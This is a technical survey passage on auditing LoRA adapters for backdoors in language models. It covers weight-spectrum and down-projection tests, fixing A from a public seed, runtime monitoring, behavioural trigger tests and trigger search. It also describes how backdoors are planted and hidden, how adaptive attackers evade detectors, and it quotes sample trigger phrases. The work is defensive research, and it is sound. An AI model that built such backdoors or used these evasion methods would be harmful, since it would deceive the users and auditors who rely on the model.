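Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, test a related method on a larger, 4-billion-parameter model. They take the strongest input-side singular vectors of the weight changes and look for tokens whose internal representations point the same way. There is good reason to expect the trigger among these tokens, because training changes these weights, as it changes A, along the inputs in the training data.

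The method ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. When it did, words from the payload came first. But the method ranked the trigger just as high in a control model trained on the same trigger with normal answers. It therefore finds text that the model learned to respond to, and the auditor still has to test whether that text changes the model's behaviour. On the output side, words associated with refusing requests seemed to reveal one LoRA backdoor, but comparison with its control showed that they were not evidence of one.

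These methods may work less well on ordinary LoRA adapters than on full fine-tunes. If A has barely moved, the update's input directions all lie in the span of A's random starting rows. At rank 16 and width 4,096, the closest match to a given trigger direction in that span has a cosine of about 1/16. But if the attacker has put a sharp trigger detector into A, the span must contain a much closer match, so the input side of the product should be more informative than in an ordinary adapter.

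### Attackers who prepare for the audit

Auditing the product prevents an attacker from hiding a component by moving its strength from B to A, but the attacker can still shape the product itself. Pitzalis and colleagues report no test against an attacker who imitates the spectra of clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to their detector, and suggest that an adaptive attacker might spread the malicious update more evenly.

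Sun and colleagues did test such attackers, assuming they could train a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data and use it to adjust a finished adapter's weights. Random noise never fooled the detector, even when it was strong enough to damage the adapter, but targeted changes did, as these selected average results show.

| Rate of evading PEFTGuard | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
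| 0% (original adapters) | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 65% | 79.1% | 97.1% |
| 87% | 57.0% | 97.0% |
| 100% | 45.5% | 96.9% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion considerably weakens the attack. It did make the backdoor less reliable, but in these cases accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed, so an ordinary user would notice nothing. A backdoor that works about half the time could still be useful to an attacker, and the averages hide large differences between adapters. These attackers also began with a finished adapter, and someone who took the audit into account throughout training might lose less reliability.

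Khilar's results suggest the same for the input side. When the attacker knew the statistic and trained against it, the method did not identify the trigger for either backdoor design at any setting tested. The backdoors still worked every time, with no loss of clean accuracy. However, in all eight of these models the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, and only the combined ranking missed it. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs, and found that none withstood both kinds of evasion they tried.

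An attacker who fixes B and puts the trigger into A can only produce the payload through B's existing output directions. If the payload is unrelated to those directions, it needs a much larger output, which should appear as a large singular value and a high top share unless the attacker spreads the payload over many layers. If the payload uses the same output directions as the advertised task, the spectrum may look normal. The auditor then has to examine the input directions, using the product or direct tests of A.

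## Testing the down-projection or fixing it in advance

An auditor can also look for the trigger directly in the down-projection matrix, A. This works best when the auditor knows A's initial random values, because any difference from them came from training or tampering. A stricter approach is to prevent the publisher from choosing A at all, so that any backdoor has to appear in the up-projection matrix, B.

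### Subtracting a known starting matrix

Software generates A's starting values from a number called the random seed. If the publisher discloses the seed, the auditor can regenerate the starting matrix A₀ and compute A − A₀.

In the earlier example, shifting each of a row's entries by 0.00014 was enough to make the row sensitive to one input. The shift is hard to see in A, but subtracting A₀ leaves only the shift, and its pattern of signs gives the input direction that the row has learned to detect. Storing A in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changes its starting values by at most 0.00003, which is too little to erase the shift.

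Plain subtraction fails if the publisher has rewritten the adapter as BM and M⁻¹A. A safer calculation removes from each row of A whatever lies in the row space of A₀:

A·(I − A₀ᵀ·(A₀·A₀ᵀ)⁻¹·A₀)

Suppose a layer has three inputs, the third of which is the trigger, and A₀ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Training changes A to (0.6, 0.8, 0.5), and the publisher then doubles A and halves B, so the file contains (1.2, 1.6, 1). Subtracting A₀ gives (0.6, 0.8, 1), which seems to involve all three inputs. The formula gives (0, 0, 1), which is the trigger direction.

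The auditor can check a disclosed seed with Zhu and colleagues' similarity score, which M does not affect. Two unrelated row spaces of rank 16 and width 4,096 score about 0.004 on average, while a correct A₀ should score close to 1 unless training changed A substantially. If the publisher discloses no seed, the auditor can try popular ones, such as 42, because the check takes little compute. The same seed can give different matrices under another library version or another order of random draws, so a failed match doesn't prove tampering.

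A large difference is not suspicious in itself. An adapter for medical questions, for example, should have learned directions that respond to medical text. The auditor has to look for directions that the advertised task does not explain.

### Comparing A with honest adapters

Without the seed, the auditor can check whether A looks like what the standard software produces. Liang and colleagues give the default variance of A's initial entries. The following values are calculated from that variance for a width of 4,096 and a rank of 16, assuming the usual uniform distribution.

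| Property of an untrained A | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Size of the largest entry | just under 0.0156 |
| Length of a row | 0.577, with a standard deviation of 0.004 |
| Cosine between two rows | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016 |
| Largest cosine among the 120 pairs of rows | about 0.04 |

An entry of 0.03 or a row of length 0.7 would show that A has changed during training or did not start from the standard initialization. Honest training also changes A, so the auditor needs the same measurements from honest adapters with similar learning rates and training lengths.

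A careful attacker can pass these tests by choosing an M that makes the rows of M⁻¹A perpendicular, gives each a length of 0.577 and spreads one sensitive row over all 16. Honest makers who initialize A from the model's activations or weights will fail them. Row lengths and angles can help find careless tampering and unusual training methods, but the row space is a better basis for a test because M doesn't change it.

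### How much of a candidate trigger A can read

Let x be the activation vector that a suspected trigger produces at a layer's input. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of A, then

share of x that A can read = ‖Vᵀ·x‖² / ‖x‖²

This test is the input-side version of the earlier one for B's column space. For a random A, the share again averages 16/4,096, or 0.39 percent.

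An auditor who tests many candidates will find some higher shares by chance. The share for one random direction follows a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2,040, and only about one direction in 150,000 exceeds 1.3 percent. The largest share among 150,000 candidates, roughly the vocabulary size of a large language model, should therefore be about 1.3 percent. Testing all of them on 196 matrices raises the expected maximum only to about 1.6 percent.

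A strong trigger detector stands out against this background. If one row of A has a cosine of 0.5 with the trigger direction, the share is at least 25 percent. A cosine of 0.2 gives at least 4 percent.

The test misses weaker detectors. To reach 1.3 percent, a row needs a cosine of about 0.1 with the trigger, which makes it respond about six times as strongly to the trigger as to an unrelated input of the same length. This test would miss the row in the example with the shift of 0.00014, although the known-seed test would expose it. The test is also less sensitive at higher ranks. At rank 64, the average share is 1.6 percent, and the largest of 150,000 shares is about 3 percent.

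### Why a high or low overlap can mislead

These thresholds assume that A is still random. Honest training moves A towards the inputs in the data, which have a lot in common because a language model's activations are not spread evenly over all directions. Suppose half of every activation's squared length lies along one shared direction, and training has given one row of A a cosine of 0.3 with that direction. Every token's share then rises by about 4.5 percentage points, so nearly all 150,000 candidates exceed the threshold. The auditor can reduce this problem by subtracting the average activation from each candidate and comparing the resulting ranking with rankings from honest adapters, much as Khilar did for full fine-tunes.

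Choosing the candidates is harder because a vocabulary list covers only triggers that show up in the activation of a single token, and attackers can use other kinds. In *LoRA-Patch*, a study of defenses against backdoored adapters, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five attacks, including one that depends on context. On Llama-3-8B, that attack succeeded on 82.8 percent of harmful requests containing the trigger. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* also covers backdoors triggered by a double-negative sentence pattern and others triggered by a combination of two concepts.

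To test for such triggers, the auditor has to run the base model on whole passages and collect activations from its later layers. The auditor can't test every possible passage, but can take the main directions in A and collect the text that activates them most, as Ward and colleagues did with their rank-one adapters. This finds a trigger only if the collected text contains something close to it.

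Even an A that passes every practical test might have been tampered with. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can tamper with the random features of a simple neural network so that no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard.

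The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a cosine activation, whose random features stay fixed after they are drawn. Nobody has shown that it extends to LoRA adapters in a transformer. But the dishonest trainer in the theorem tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the agreed procedure, so a defender has good reason to control where A's random numbers come from.

### Fixing A from a public seed

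Under a fixed-A rule, the auditor generates A from a public seed. The publisher trains B with A frozen and uploads only B, and the user's software regenerates A.

Once A is fixed, B determines the whole update. A random A has independent rows, so the auditor can even recover B from the update:

B = ΔW·Aᵀ·(A·Aᵀ)⁻¹

Two different B matrices therefore give two different updates. The adapter also can no longer be rewritten without changing the update, because the only M that leaves A unchanged is the identity. If the auditor chooses an A whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, B has the same nonzero singular values as BA. With the standard random values for A, the singular values of BA are within about 6 percent of those of B divided by 1.73.

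An attacker can still train a backdoor, but it has to show in B. Suppose the fixed A has the rows (0.5, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.9, −0.3), and the third input is the trigger. To copy the first input to the first output and the trigger to the second, the attacker needs a B with the rows (0.97, 2.58) and (0.65, −1.61). An honest publisher who wanted only to copy the first input could leave the second row at zero.

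The auditor multiplies the second row by A and gets (0, −1.52, 1). The second output therefore responds to the trigger, but it responds more strongly, and with the opposite sign, to the second input. The response to the second input is a side effect of the fixed A, whose two mixtures of the three inputs don't let B isolate the trigger.

The same difficulty arises at realistic sizes. Two unrelated inputs of width 4,096 typically have a cosine of about 1/64. After a random A reduces each to 16 numbers, the cosine is typically about 1/4. A payload tied to the trigger at one layer will therefore leak onto ordinary inputs much more than if the attacker could choose A.

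The attacker can counter this by using many layers, or by choosing a trigger that happens to produce a strong response in the fixed A. The best of 150,000 random candidates produces a response only about 1.8 times as strong as the average. The frozen base model could also detect the trigger itself, though the adapter would still need B to write the direction that activates the backdoor.

An auditor who examines B together with the known A has all the information in the adapter's weights, but still has to recognise the backdoor. This requires new reference data, because the published detectors were trained on adapters in which both matrices had been trained. If all publishers use the same A, the data is easier to collect because the auditor can compare their B matrices directly.

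The rule works only if the publisher supplies only B. Adapter files can also contain biases or complete replacement layers, so the auditor has to reject these or inspect them separately. The user's software must also ignore any A in the upload. Different random-number generators can produce a different A from the same seed, so the auditor can publish A itself along with the seed.

### What a frozen A costs in accuracy

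Zhu and colleagues found that freezing A barely lowered scores on the GLUE tests. In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) tested this on larger models. They froze A at random values to make separately trained adapters easier to combine, not for security. The table gives their results for a fully trained B, followed by further results from Zhu and colleagues. Higher scores are better throughout.

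| Model and test | Only B trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, eight language-understanding tests | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K mathematics | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, HumanEval programming, one attempt | 43.2 | 34.7 |
| Mistral-7B, eight language-understanding tests | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K mathematics | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval programming, one attempt | 33.8 | 33.8 |
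| BART-large, CNN/DailyMail news summaries | 43.7 | 44.0 |
| Vision transformer, VLCS, image source used in training | 77.4 | 73.5 |
| Vision transformer, TerraIncognita, location used in training | 79.9 | 87.3 |
| Vision transformer, TerraIncognita, a new location (L100) | 16.6 | 41.4 |

Within each row, the two kinds of adapter have the same rank, except for BART-large, where the frozen-A adapter has rank 16 and the ordinary one has rank 8.

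The results for language models are encouraging, but the large gain on HumanEval with Llama-3-8B is less convincing than it looks. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA with the same settings as their own method, and those settings may not suit ordinary LoRA. The gain did not recur on Mistral-7B, and Wang and colleagues found losses on both GSM8K and HumanEval.

Zhu and colleagues also report that freezing A raised the MMLU score of Llama-2-7B from 44.8 to 45.4 at rank 32. The 45.4 average doesn't fit the four category scores beside it, which have an unweighted mean of 43.0, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. At rank 64 the average was 46.5, which fits the category scores for that rank better.

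The clearest evidence against freezing A comes from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where accuracy fell by more than seven points at the training location and about 25 at one of the new ones. Doubling the rank hardly helped. Zhu and colleagues describe the dataset as hard for low-rank adapters in general, and full fine-tuning reached 95 percent at the training location. A site that required a fixed A would probably lose little accuracy on common language tasks but would need an exception, with a fuller audit, for tasks like this one.

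Zhang and colleagues also trained a version in which 90 percent of B's entries are zero. On Llama-3-8B it scored 86.8 on language understanding and 62.7 on GSM8K, half a point below the full B on each. The auditor has fewer numbers to inspect in this version, but also has to check the positions of the nonzero entries, because the publisher's data determines them.

### Who chooses the seed

The publisher must not supply A, because a publisher who can choose A freely can put a trigger detector in it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to secure the randomness when someone else does the training. The person checking the model can supply it, the trainer can prove that it was drawn correctly, or several servers can generate it jointly, which works if at least one of them is honest.

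For adapters, the simplest choice is for the auditor or the hosting site to supply the seed. In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, the user also needs proof that the agreed training took place, and producing that proof takes far more work than the training itself. Under the fixed-A rule, the publisher can use any data and training method, because the auditor inspects the resulting B instead of verifying the training. If publishers don't trust the auditor either, they can generate the seed jointly so that no one controls it.

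Letting the publisher choose only the seed from which a standard generator produces A is less dangerous than accepting an arbitrary A. A publisher who tried all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds could expect to find one whose A reads about 1.9 percent of a chosen trigger direction at one layer. That is only five times the average share, and the same seed would also have to work for all the other layers. But this calculation covers only one simple kind of search, and there is no need to let the publisher choose the seed at all.

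The auditor also has to decide whether all adapters should share a seed. A shared seed gives every adapter the same A, which makes their B matrices easy to compare. But Zhang and colleagues show that adapters with independently drawn A matrices are nearly perpendicular to each other, which helps when a user combines them. A shared seed would remove this near-perpendicularity. When they merged four adapters with independent A matrices, the result scored 40.5 on HumanEval, compared with 13.0 for ordinary LoRA adapters merged by the same method. Ordinary LoRA did about two points better on mathematics and language understanding.

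Liang and colleagues' theory suggests that initializing A with a small variance makes training less sensitive to backdoor examples, but an attacker who controls training can compensate with a larger B.

### Cleaning adapters that are already public

The fixed-A rule can't be applied to existing adapters, because their publishers already chose A and trained B to match it. Replacing A with a new random matrix would probably destroy the advertised skill along with the backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* shuffled the columns of a poisoned B so that they were paired with the wrong rows of A, then merged the shuffled adapter into the base model and trained a new adapter on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor worked 0 percent of the time, the same as with the clean base model, so the shuffled adapter seemed to have kept nothing useful to the attacker.

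A user might instead keep both matrices and continue training on clean data. This often fails, and the gradient formula for A suggests why. Each training example changes A only along its own input h, so examples without the trigger don't change how A responds to a trigger direction perpendicular to their inputs, though with Adam this holds only roughly. When Huo and colleagues tried this on five backdoored adapters for Llama-3-8B, attack success averaged 76.8 percent before clean fine-tuning and 78.4 percent afterwards. Pruning the adapters left it at 80.2 percent, while adding a correction to the model's activations during inference reduced it to 39.0 percent.

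Cleaning becomes harder once someone has merged a poisoned adapter into the base model. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, study backdoored base models that users fine-tune with LoRA on clean data. They analyse a linear classifier and show that the new adapter overrides the backdoor if its scale exceeds

(ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor favours the attacker's answer, and ρ_eff measures how much better the new update matches the clean task than the trigger. σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base weights and the update. If ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25 and σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, the scale must exceed 40, but a common setting is 2. Luong and Chen found that σ_pre was much larger than σ_Δ in every layer of BERT and RoBERTa models. Users should therefore audit an adapter before merging it and keep the original file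 so they can subtract the update later.

If the auditor has found the trigger direction v, with length 1, replacing A with A·(I − v·vᵀ) removes the layer's response to it. If the trigger is unknown, the auditor could instead restrict A to the input directions that ordinary text uses. In the earlier example of two adapters that behave identically on ordinary inputs, the malicious one had a down-projection of (1, 0, 1), with the trigger as the third feature. Ordinary inputs use only the first two features, so keeping only those gives (1, 0, 0), the harmless adapter's down-projection.

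Another possibility is to convert a published adapter to a public A. If Q is the public matrix, with perpendicular rows of length 1, and Σ is the covariance of ordinary inputs, Lemma 4.1 of Zhu and colleagues gives the best new up-projection as

B_new = B·A·Σ·Qᵀ·(Q·Σ·Qᵀ)⁻¹

B_new then lacks any output direction that the old adapter writes only when the trigger is present, provided that the trigger's input direction is absent from the ordinary text. But Q may respond to the trigger by chance and push the output along the task's own directions. Both methods are derived from algebra, and neither seems to have a published test on a real backdoored adapter. They would also fail if the trigger uses the same input directions as ordinary text, which is likely in later layers.

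*Suppression Is Not Erasure* does test projection, mainly on B. It uses the polite endings described earlier to find the direction in which each layer's adapter output changes most, then removes that direction from B. In the main test, on a small Qwen model, this reduced attack success from 60.4 percent to zero without any knowledge of the trigger. On another model, Spark-X2.6-4B, the same kind of projection, calibrated with the trigger itself, reduced attack success only from 17.5 to 16.2 percent. The paper attributes this to the backdoor being spread over all the adapter's directions.

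The experimenters also checked how quickly a cleaned model relearned the backdoor from five poisoned examples.

| Treatment | Before relearning | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed from B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One direction removed from both A and B | 0% | 48.7% | 100% |
| Six directions removed from both A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B set to zero, which restores the base model | 0% | 0% | 100% |

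So changing A as well as B removed more of the backdoor, although another version of the single two-sided step still gave 100 percent after one pass. The practical difference is small, because even the clean base model learned the backdoor by the second pass. Fast relearning is mainly useful as evidence of how much of the backdoor was left.

The experimenters merged the cleaned adapter into the base model before these tests, so A no longer existed as a separate matrix. A user who continues to train the adapter file itself has more reason to clean A, because if A still responds to the trigger, poisoned examples produce a gradient that restores the direction removed from B. The experimenters found such a gradient in all 168 modules, with about 31 times as much energy in that direction as expected by chance.

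Cleaning may leave the adapter of little use. Removing one direction from B gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 23.3 on clean answers, compared with 24.6 when B was set to zero, which disables the adapter. Perplexity fell to 6.5 when the repair also used directions from a separately trained clean adapter, but anyone with clean task data can train such an adapter directly. In the same study, training a new adapter on 100 clean examples took 69 seconds, so users who have the data may do better to retrain from a public A than to repair a suspicious file.

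## Watching the adapter while it runs

A running adapter computes A·h at every token of a prompt, and its host can record those values. If A contains a trigger detector, the values show its response when the trigger appears, so the host can reject the prompt before the model answers. Behavioural tests use only the model's answers, so their results don't depend on whether the trigger is in A or B.

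### What the trigger does to A·h

B's only input is A·h, a vector of r numbers. If a triggered prompt and an ordinary one produce the same vector at a layer, B's output there is the same for both. So if an adapter adds its payload at that layer only when the trigger is present, the trigger must produce a value of A·h that ordinary prompts don't.

A·h can be unusual without being large. Suppose ordinary inputs to a rank-two adapter give an A·h of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the trigger gives (1, −1). Each number stays within its usual range, and the vector has a length of 1.41 in all three cases. If B has the single row (1, −1), it outputs 0 for both ordinary inputs and 2 for the trigger. A monitor that records only the length of A·h would miss this trigger, but one that also checks whether the two numbers are equal would catch it.

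Clean prompts alone may never show the unusual value. In the earlier example, the down-projections (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) give the same result on every input whose third feature is 0, so an auditor could run a million such inputs without finding a difference. Clean prompts can establish the normal range of A·h, but a departure from it appears only when someone sends the trigger or something close to it. (If the adapter writes a constant shift and leaves detection to the frozen model, A·h need not be unusual even then.)

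### How LoRAScan scores a prompt

*LoRAScan* uses this idea to filter prompts for a downloaded adapter on a trusted base model. The host needs access to the adapter's internal values and 40 ordinary prompts, which the experimenters took from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. It needs no examples of backdoors. The preparation has four steps:

1. Run the clean prompts and record the size of A·h at every token and every insertion site, meaning every layer with its own A and B.
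2. For each prompt and site, compute a spike score, s = M·log(1 + M/m), where M is the largest size at any token and m is the average over all tokens.
3. Keep the 5 percent of sites whose spike scores have the smallest standard deviation across the clean prompts.
4. At each of these sites, subtract the clean mean from the spike score and divide by the standard deviation. The average over the sites is the prompt's overall score.

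The rejection threshold is the median overall score of the clean prompts plus 4.45 times the median absolute deviation of those scores, which is the typical distance of a score from the median. The host computes each new prompt's overall score in a single pass through the model and rejects any prompt that scores above the threshold.

The spike score, s, is higher when the response is concentrated at a few tokens. If A·h has size 1 at all ten tokens of a prompt, s is 0.69. If the size is 3 at all ten, s is 2.08, but if it is 3 at one token and 1 at the other nine, s is 3.76. The third step favours sites where such a spike would stand out. A score of 3 stands out where clean prompts score between 2.0 and 2.2, but not where they score between 1 and 5.

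The experimenters tested the filter on 75 backdoored adapters from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark. The adapters cover every combination of five models (7 to 13 billion parameters), five attacks and three payloads. The payloads are answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and inserting negative phrases. Some attacks use a single word or phrase as the trigger, one needs several parts in the right order, and another plants several independent triggers.

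The filter rejected 98.49 percent of 12,475 triggered prompts and passed 96.59 percent of an equal number of clean ones. Its lowest rejection rate for triggered prompts was 94.95 percent, on harmful requests to OpenChat. ONION, a filter that looks for odd words in the text, rejected 72.10 percent of triggered prompts overall. Preparing an adapter took about 12 seconds, and checking a prompt took about 30 milliseconds. The host has to keep the adapter separate from the base model, because merging them removes A.

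The filter rejected 3.4 percent of clean prompts, although its threshold should reject only about 0.1 percent if the scores follow a normal distribution. One likely reason is that the same 40 prompts are used to select the steadiest sites and to set the threshold, which makes those sites look steadier than they are. The test prompts may also differ from Alpaca's instructions.

At this rate, if one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, the host would reject about 3,400 clean prompts for every triggered one. A rejected prompt is therefore weak evidence that the adapter has a backdoor. The experiment didn't test any clean adapters, so it doesn't show how often the filter would reject prompts sent to one.

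### Down-projection and up-projection signals

The experimenters repeated the test with the output of B instead of A·h, and with other ways of choosing the sites. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts rejected.

| Sites monitored | Down-projection signal | Up-projection signal |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% with the steadiest clean scores | 98.49 | 92.26 |
| All sites | 81.24 | 75.22 |
| A random 5% | 54.94 | 47.56 |
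| First layer with an adapter | 48.22 | 40.44 |
| Last layer with an adapter | 12.36 | 12.46 |

With the selected sites, the down-projection signal missed about 190 triggered prompts and the up-projection signal missed about 970. Both passed almost the same share of clean prompts (96.59 and 96.64 percent), so a stricter threshold does not explain the gap. The choice of sites mattered more than the choice of signal. Monitoring every site did worse than monitoring only the steadiest 5 percent, probably because averaging in the noisier sites hides the spikes.

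The up-projection signal uses B's output at a site, B·A·h, which includes A's response to the prompt, so an auditor needs A to compute it. The 92.26 percent result is therefore not evidence that reading B's weights alone would work. The gap suggests that some of the evidence in A·h becomes harder to see after B weights and mixes the r numbers.

It is less clear that the spikes come from trigger detectors in A. A random matrix of rank 16 roughly preserves the relative lengths of its inputs, with a typical error of about 18 percent. If earlier layers make h unusually long at the trigger, even an untrained A would produce a spike. Resetting each A to its random starting values would test this, but *LoRAScan* reports no such control.

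A spike can also mark the trigger without causing the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger makes English text continue in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. This hardly matters for a filter, which rejects the whole prompt, but a repair that deletes the feature reacting to the trigger may leave the backdoor working.

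The adapters in the test were also ordinary backdoors, whose makers had not tried to hide the trigger in A or keep B looking normal. An adapter built to do both might produce larger spikes, because a B that fits the payload badly needs a larger A·h. Its maker could also train the activations to be smoother, which would weaken both the signal and the payload's effect at each layer. *LoRAScan* mentions smoothing as a possible attacker response but does not test it.

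### Putting the factors in a standard form

The size of A·h depends on how the file stores the update. In the reparametrisation example, the first feature and the trigger each give an A·h of size 1 in the original version. In the rewritten version, the sizes are 1.41 and 3.61. The adapter's output is the same in both versions, but only the rewritten one has a spike. A different M could make the trigger's value the smaller of the two.

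Rescaling A and B affects which sites are chosen. If A is ten times smaller at one site and B ten times larger, all the spike scores at that site fall to a tenth. The fourth step corrects for this by dividing by the site's standard deviation, but the third step compares raw standard deviations, so the site looks ten times steadier and is more likely to be among the 5 percent. Dividing each standard deviation by the site's mean score before ranking would fix this problem.

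For the general problem, the host can first convert the factors to the standard form of Han and colleagues, U·S·Vᵀ, with the output directions in U, the strengths in S and the input directions in Vᵀ. The host still has to decide where to put the strengths. If the new A is S·Vᵀ and the new B is U, then A·h and B·A·h have the same length because U doesn't change lengths, and the down-projection signal would lose its advantage.

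If the host uses Vᵀ alone as the new A, the size of A·h measures how much of h lies in A's row space. Weak components then count as much as strong ones, which could expose a faint trigger detector or add noise. Neither version has a published test. The 98.49 percent figure applies to the factors produced by ordinary training. The up-projection figure of 92.26 percent would stay the same however the factors were rewritten, because no M changes B·A·h.

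Hosts can also monitor a model's activations without separating A from B. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave under a hidden condition. Linear classifiers applied to the models' activations detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Some were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

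### How few poisoned examples a backdoor needs

A behavioural test compares the model's answers with and without a candidate phrase. The answers depend on the base weights and the update BA, so freezing B, rewriting the factors or moving the detector into A leaves the test unchanged. The auditor still needs a phrase close enough to the trigger.

Lelle's study of adapters that classify prompts as attacks or harmless requests shows how hard this can be. The attacker adds attacks that start with a trigger phrase to the training data and labels them harmless. The table shows how often the phrase then worked for rank-16 adapters on two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

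| Poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Some entries are averages over three training runs, but those for 5, 10 and 25 poisoned examples on the smaller model, and for 20 and 25 on the larger one, come from single runs. The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed high throughout. On the smaller model, results with 18 to 22 examples varied widely between runs. With 22 examples, success averaged 69 percent, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

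Lelle's trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Other RFC citations also triggered a fully established backdoor 96 percent of the time, but citations of other bodies' standards did so only 17 percent of the time. The section number hardly mattered. With 50 poisoned examples, RFC citations without a section number still worked 90 percent of the time, and section numbers alone only 5 percent. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor was weaker, and the exact phrase triggered it 25 percent of the time and other RFC citations 16 percent.

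### Two statistics from a list of phrases

Lelle's behavioural detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of known attacks and counts how many the adapter calls harmless. It then computes two statistics:

- the mean attack rate, which is the average over all the phrases;
- the outlier gap, which is the highest rate for any phrase minus that average.

The gap between the best phrase's success rate and the mean across phrases works well for finding narrow backdoors. In an adapter trained on 20 poisoned examples, the best phrase worked 53 percent of the time and the mean was 9 percent, a gap of 44 points. The mean is more useful when the backdoor responds to many phrases. With 50 poisoned examples, the mean rose to 32 percent. In a clean adapter, the best phrase worked 2 percent of the time and the mean was close to zero.

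The thresholds come from a comparison of 30 poisoned adapters with only four clean ones. With the trigger left out of the list, the highest values among the clean adapters were a gap of 2.5 points and a mean of 0.8 percent. The test set has 60 attacks, so one changed answer moves a phrase's rate by 1.7 points, and the threshold for the gap depends on one or two answers. None of the four clean adapters caused a false alarm, but with so few adapters the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 53 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. In a later experiment with a longer list of phrases, a clean adapter exceeded the threshold with a gap of 3.1 points.

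The same thresholds correctly classified every adapter Lelle tested on the larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. This is encouraging for an auditor who can't recalibrate for every base model, but each of the two tests included only one clean adapter.

A second trigger was much harder to find. Lelle trained three adapters on "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked 79 percent of the time on average. The adapters still reacted when the verb or the last token changed, but they did not react to the other kinds of phrase in the list. When the list left out this trigger and its variants, the poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for a clean one. The poisoned adapters' means were 1.4, 0.8 and 1.9 percent, compared with 0.4 for the clean one. An auditor who guessed nothing close to the phrase would have had only these small differences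 in the mean as evidence.

Detection is also easier because the task has only two labels, and the auditor knows that an attacker would want attacks to be labelled harmless. If an adapter writes free text, the auditor has to recognise a payload that could be almost anything, such as a false fact or a flaw in a program.

### A weight statistic and its limits

An auditor who can't guess the trigger might use Lelle's weight statistic. It is the standard deviation, across the 196 sites, of the norm of BA divided by the square root of d_in·d_out. The division makes layers of different sizes comparable.

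On the smaller Qwen model, it perfectly separated the same 30 poisoned adapters from the same four clean ones, although the lowest poisoned value was only about 1 percent above the highest clean one. It caught all six poisoned adapters that the phrase tests missed when their list contained no RFC citations. Several measures of how strongly a few singular values dominate did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.64. The entropy of the singular values in the feed-forward layers had an AUROC of 0.92, so spectral shape was still informative.

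On the 7-billion-parameter model, the same statistic had an AUROC of only 0.65. The random seed changed the statistic more than poisoning did, and the ranges for clean and poisoned adapters overlapped almost completely. The statistic also failed on the Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.56, although the average norm separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Thresholds also did not carry over between ranks. The threshold for rank 16 flagged every clean adapter at rank 32 and missed every poisoned one at rank 8.

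On the smaller Qwen model, poisoning increased the norm of BA most in the feed-forward gate layers, but the final feed-forward layers mattered more to the attack. In the replacement experiment described earlier, replacing the gate layers' outputs with clean ones reduced attack success to 10 percent at best, compared with 3 percent for the final feed-forward layers. That experiment compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, on 30 prompts.

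### Searching for an unknown trigger

Trigger inversion replaces the fixed list with a search for any text that makes the model misbehave. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* why this is harder for text than for images. Tokens are discrete, so the search can't follow a gradient smoothly from one candidate to the next. There are also many candidates. With a vocabulary of about 30,000, there are 30,000^k possible triggers of k tokens, or about 27 trillion for three tokens.

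Li and colleagues build the phrase greedily, starting from a shortlist of single tokens and adding one at a time. A search that tried all 30,000 tokens at each of three positions, keeping only the best each time, would test 90,000 candidates. With 20 prompts per candidate and 30 milliseconds per prompt, this would take about 15 hours, or less with batching. A greedy search can fail if the first token has little effect without the others.

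The search also has to avoid words that naturally suggest the target answer. "Excellent" makes a review classifier more likely to answer "positive" even if it has no backdoor. Li and colleagues therefore compare each candidate's activations with those of clean examples from the target class. They treat a candidate as a trigger if it causes many unusually confident errors.

Longer triggers remain difficult to find. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several search methods on text classifiers, including small Qwen and Flan-T5 models, and its own discrete search did best. Some of the other methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" only in certain settings, and they fell furthest behind on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition where gradient-based searches had a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia models, comparable to sampling sentences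 at random.

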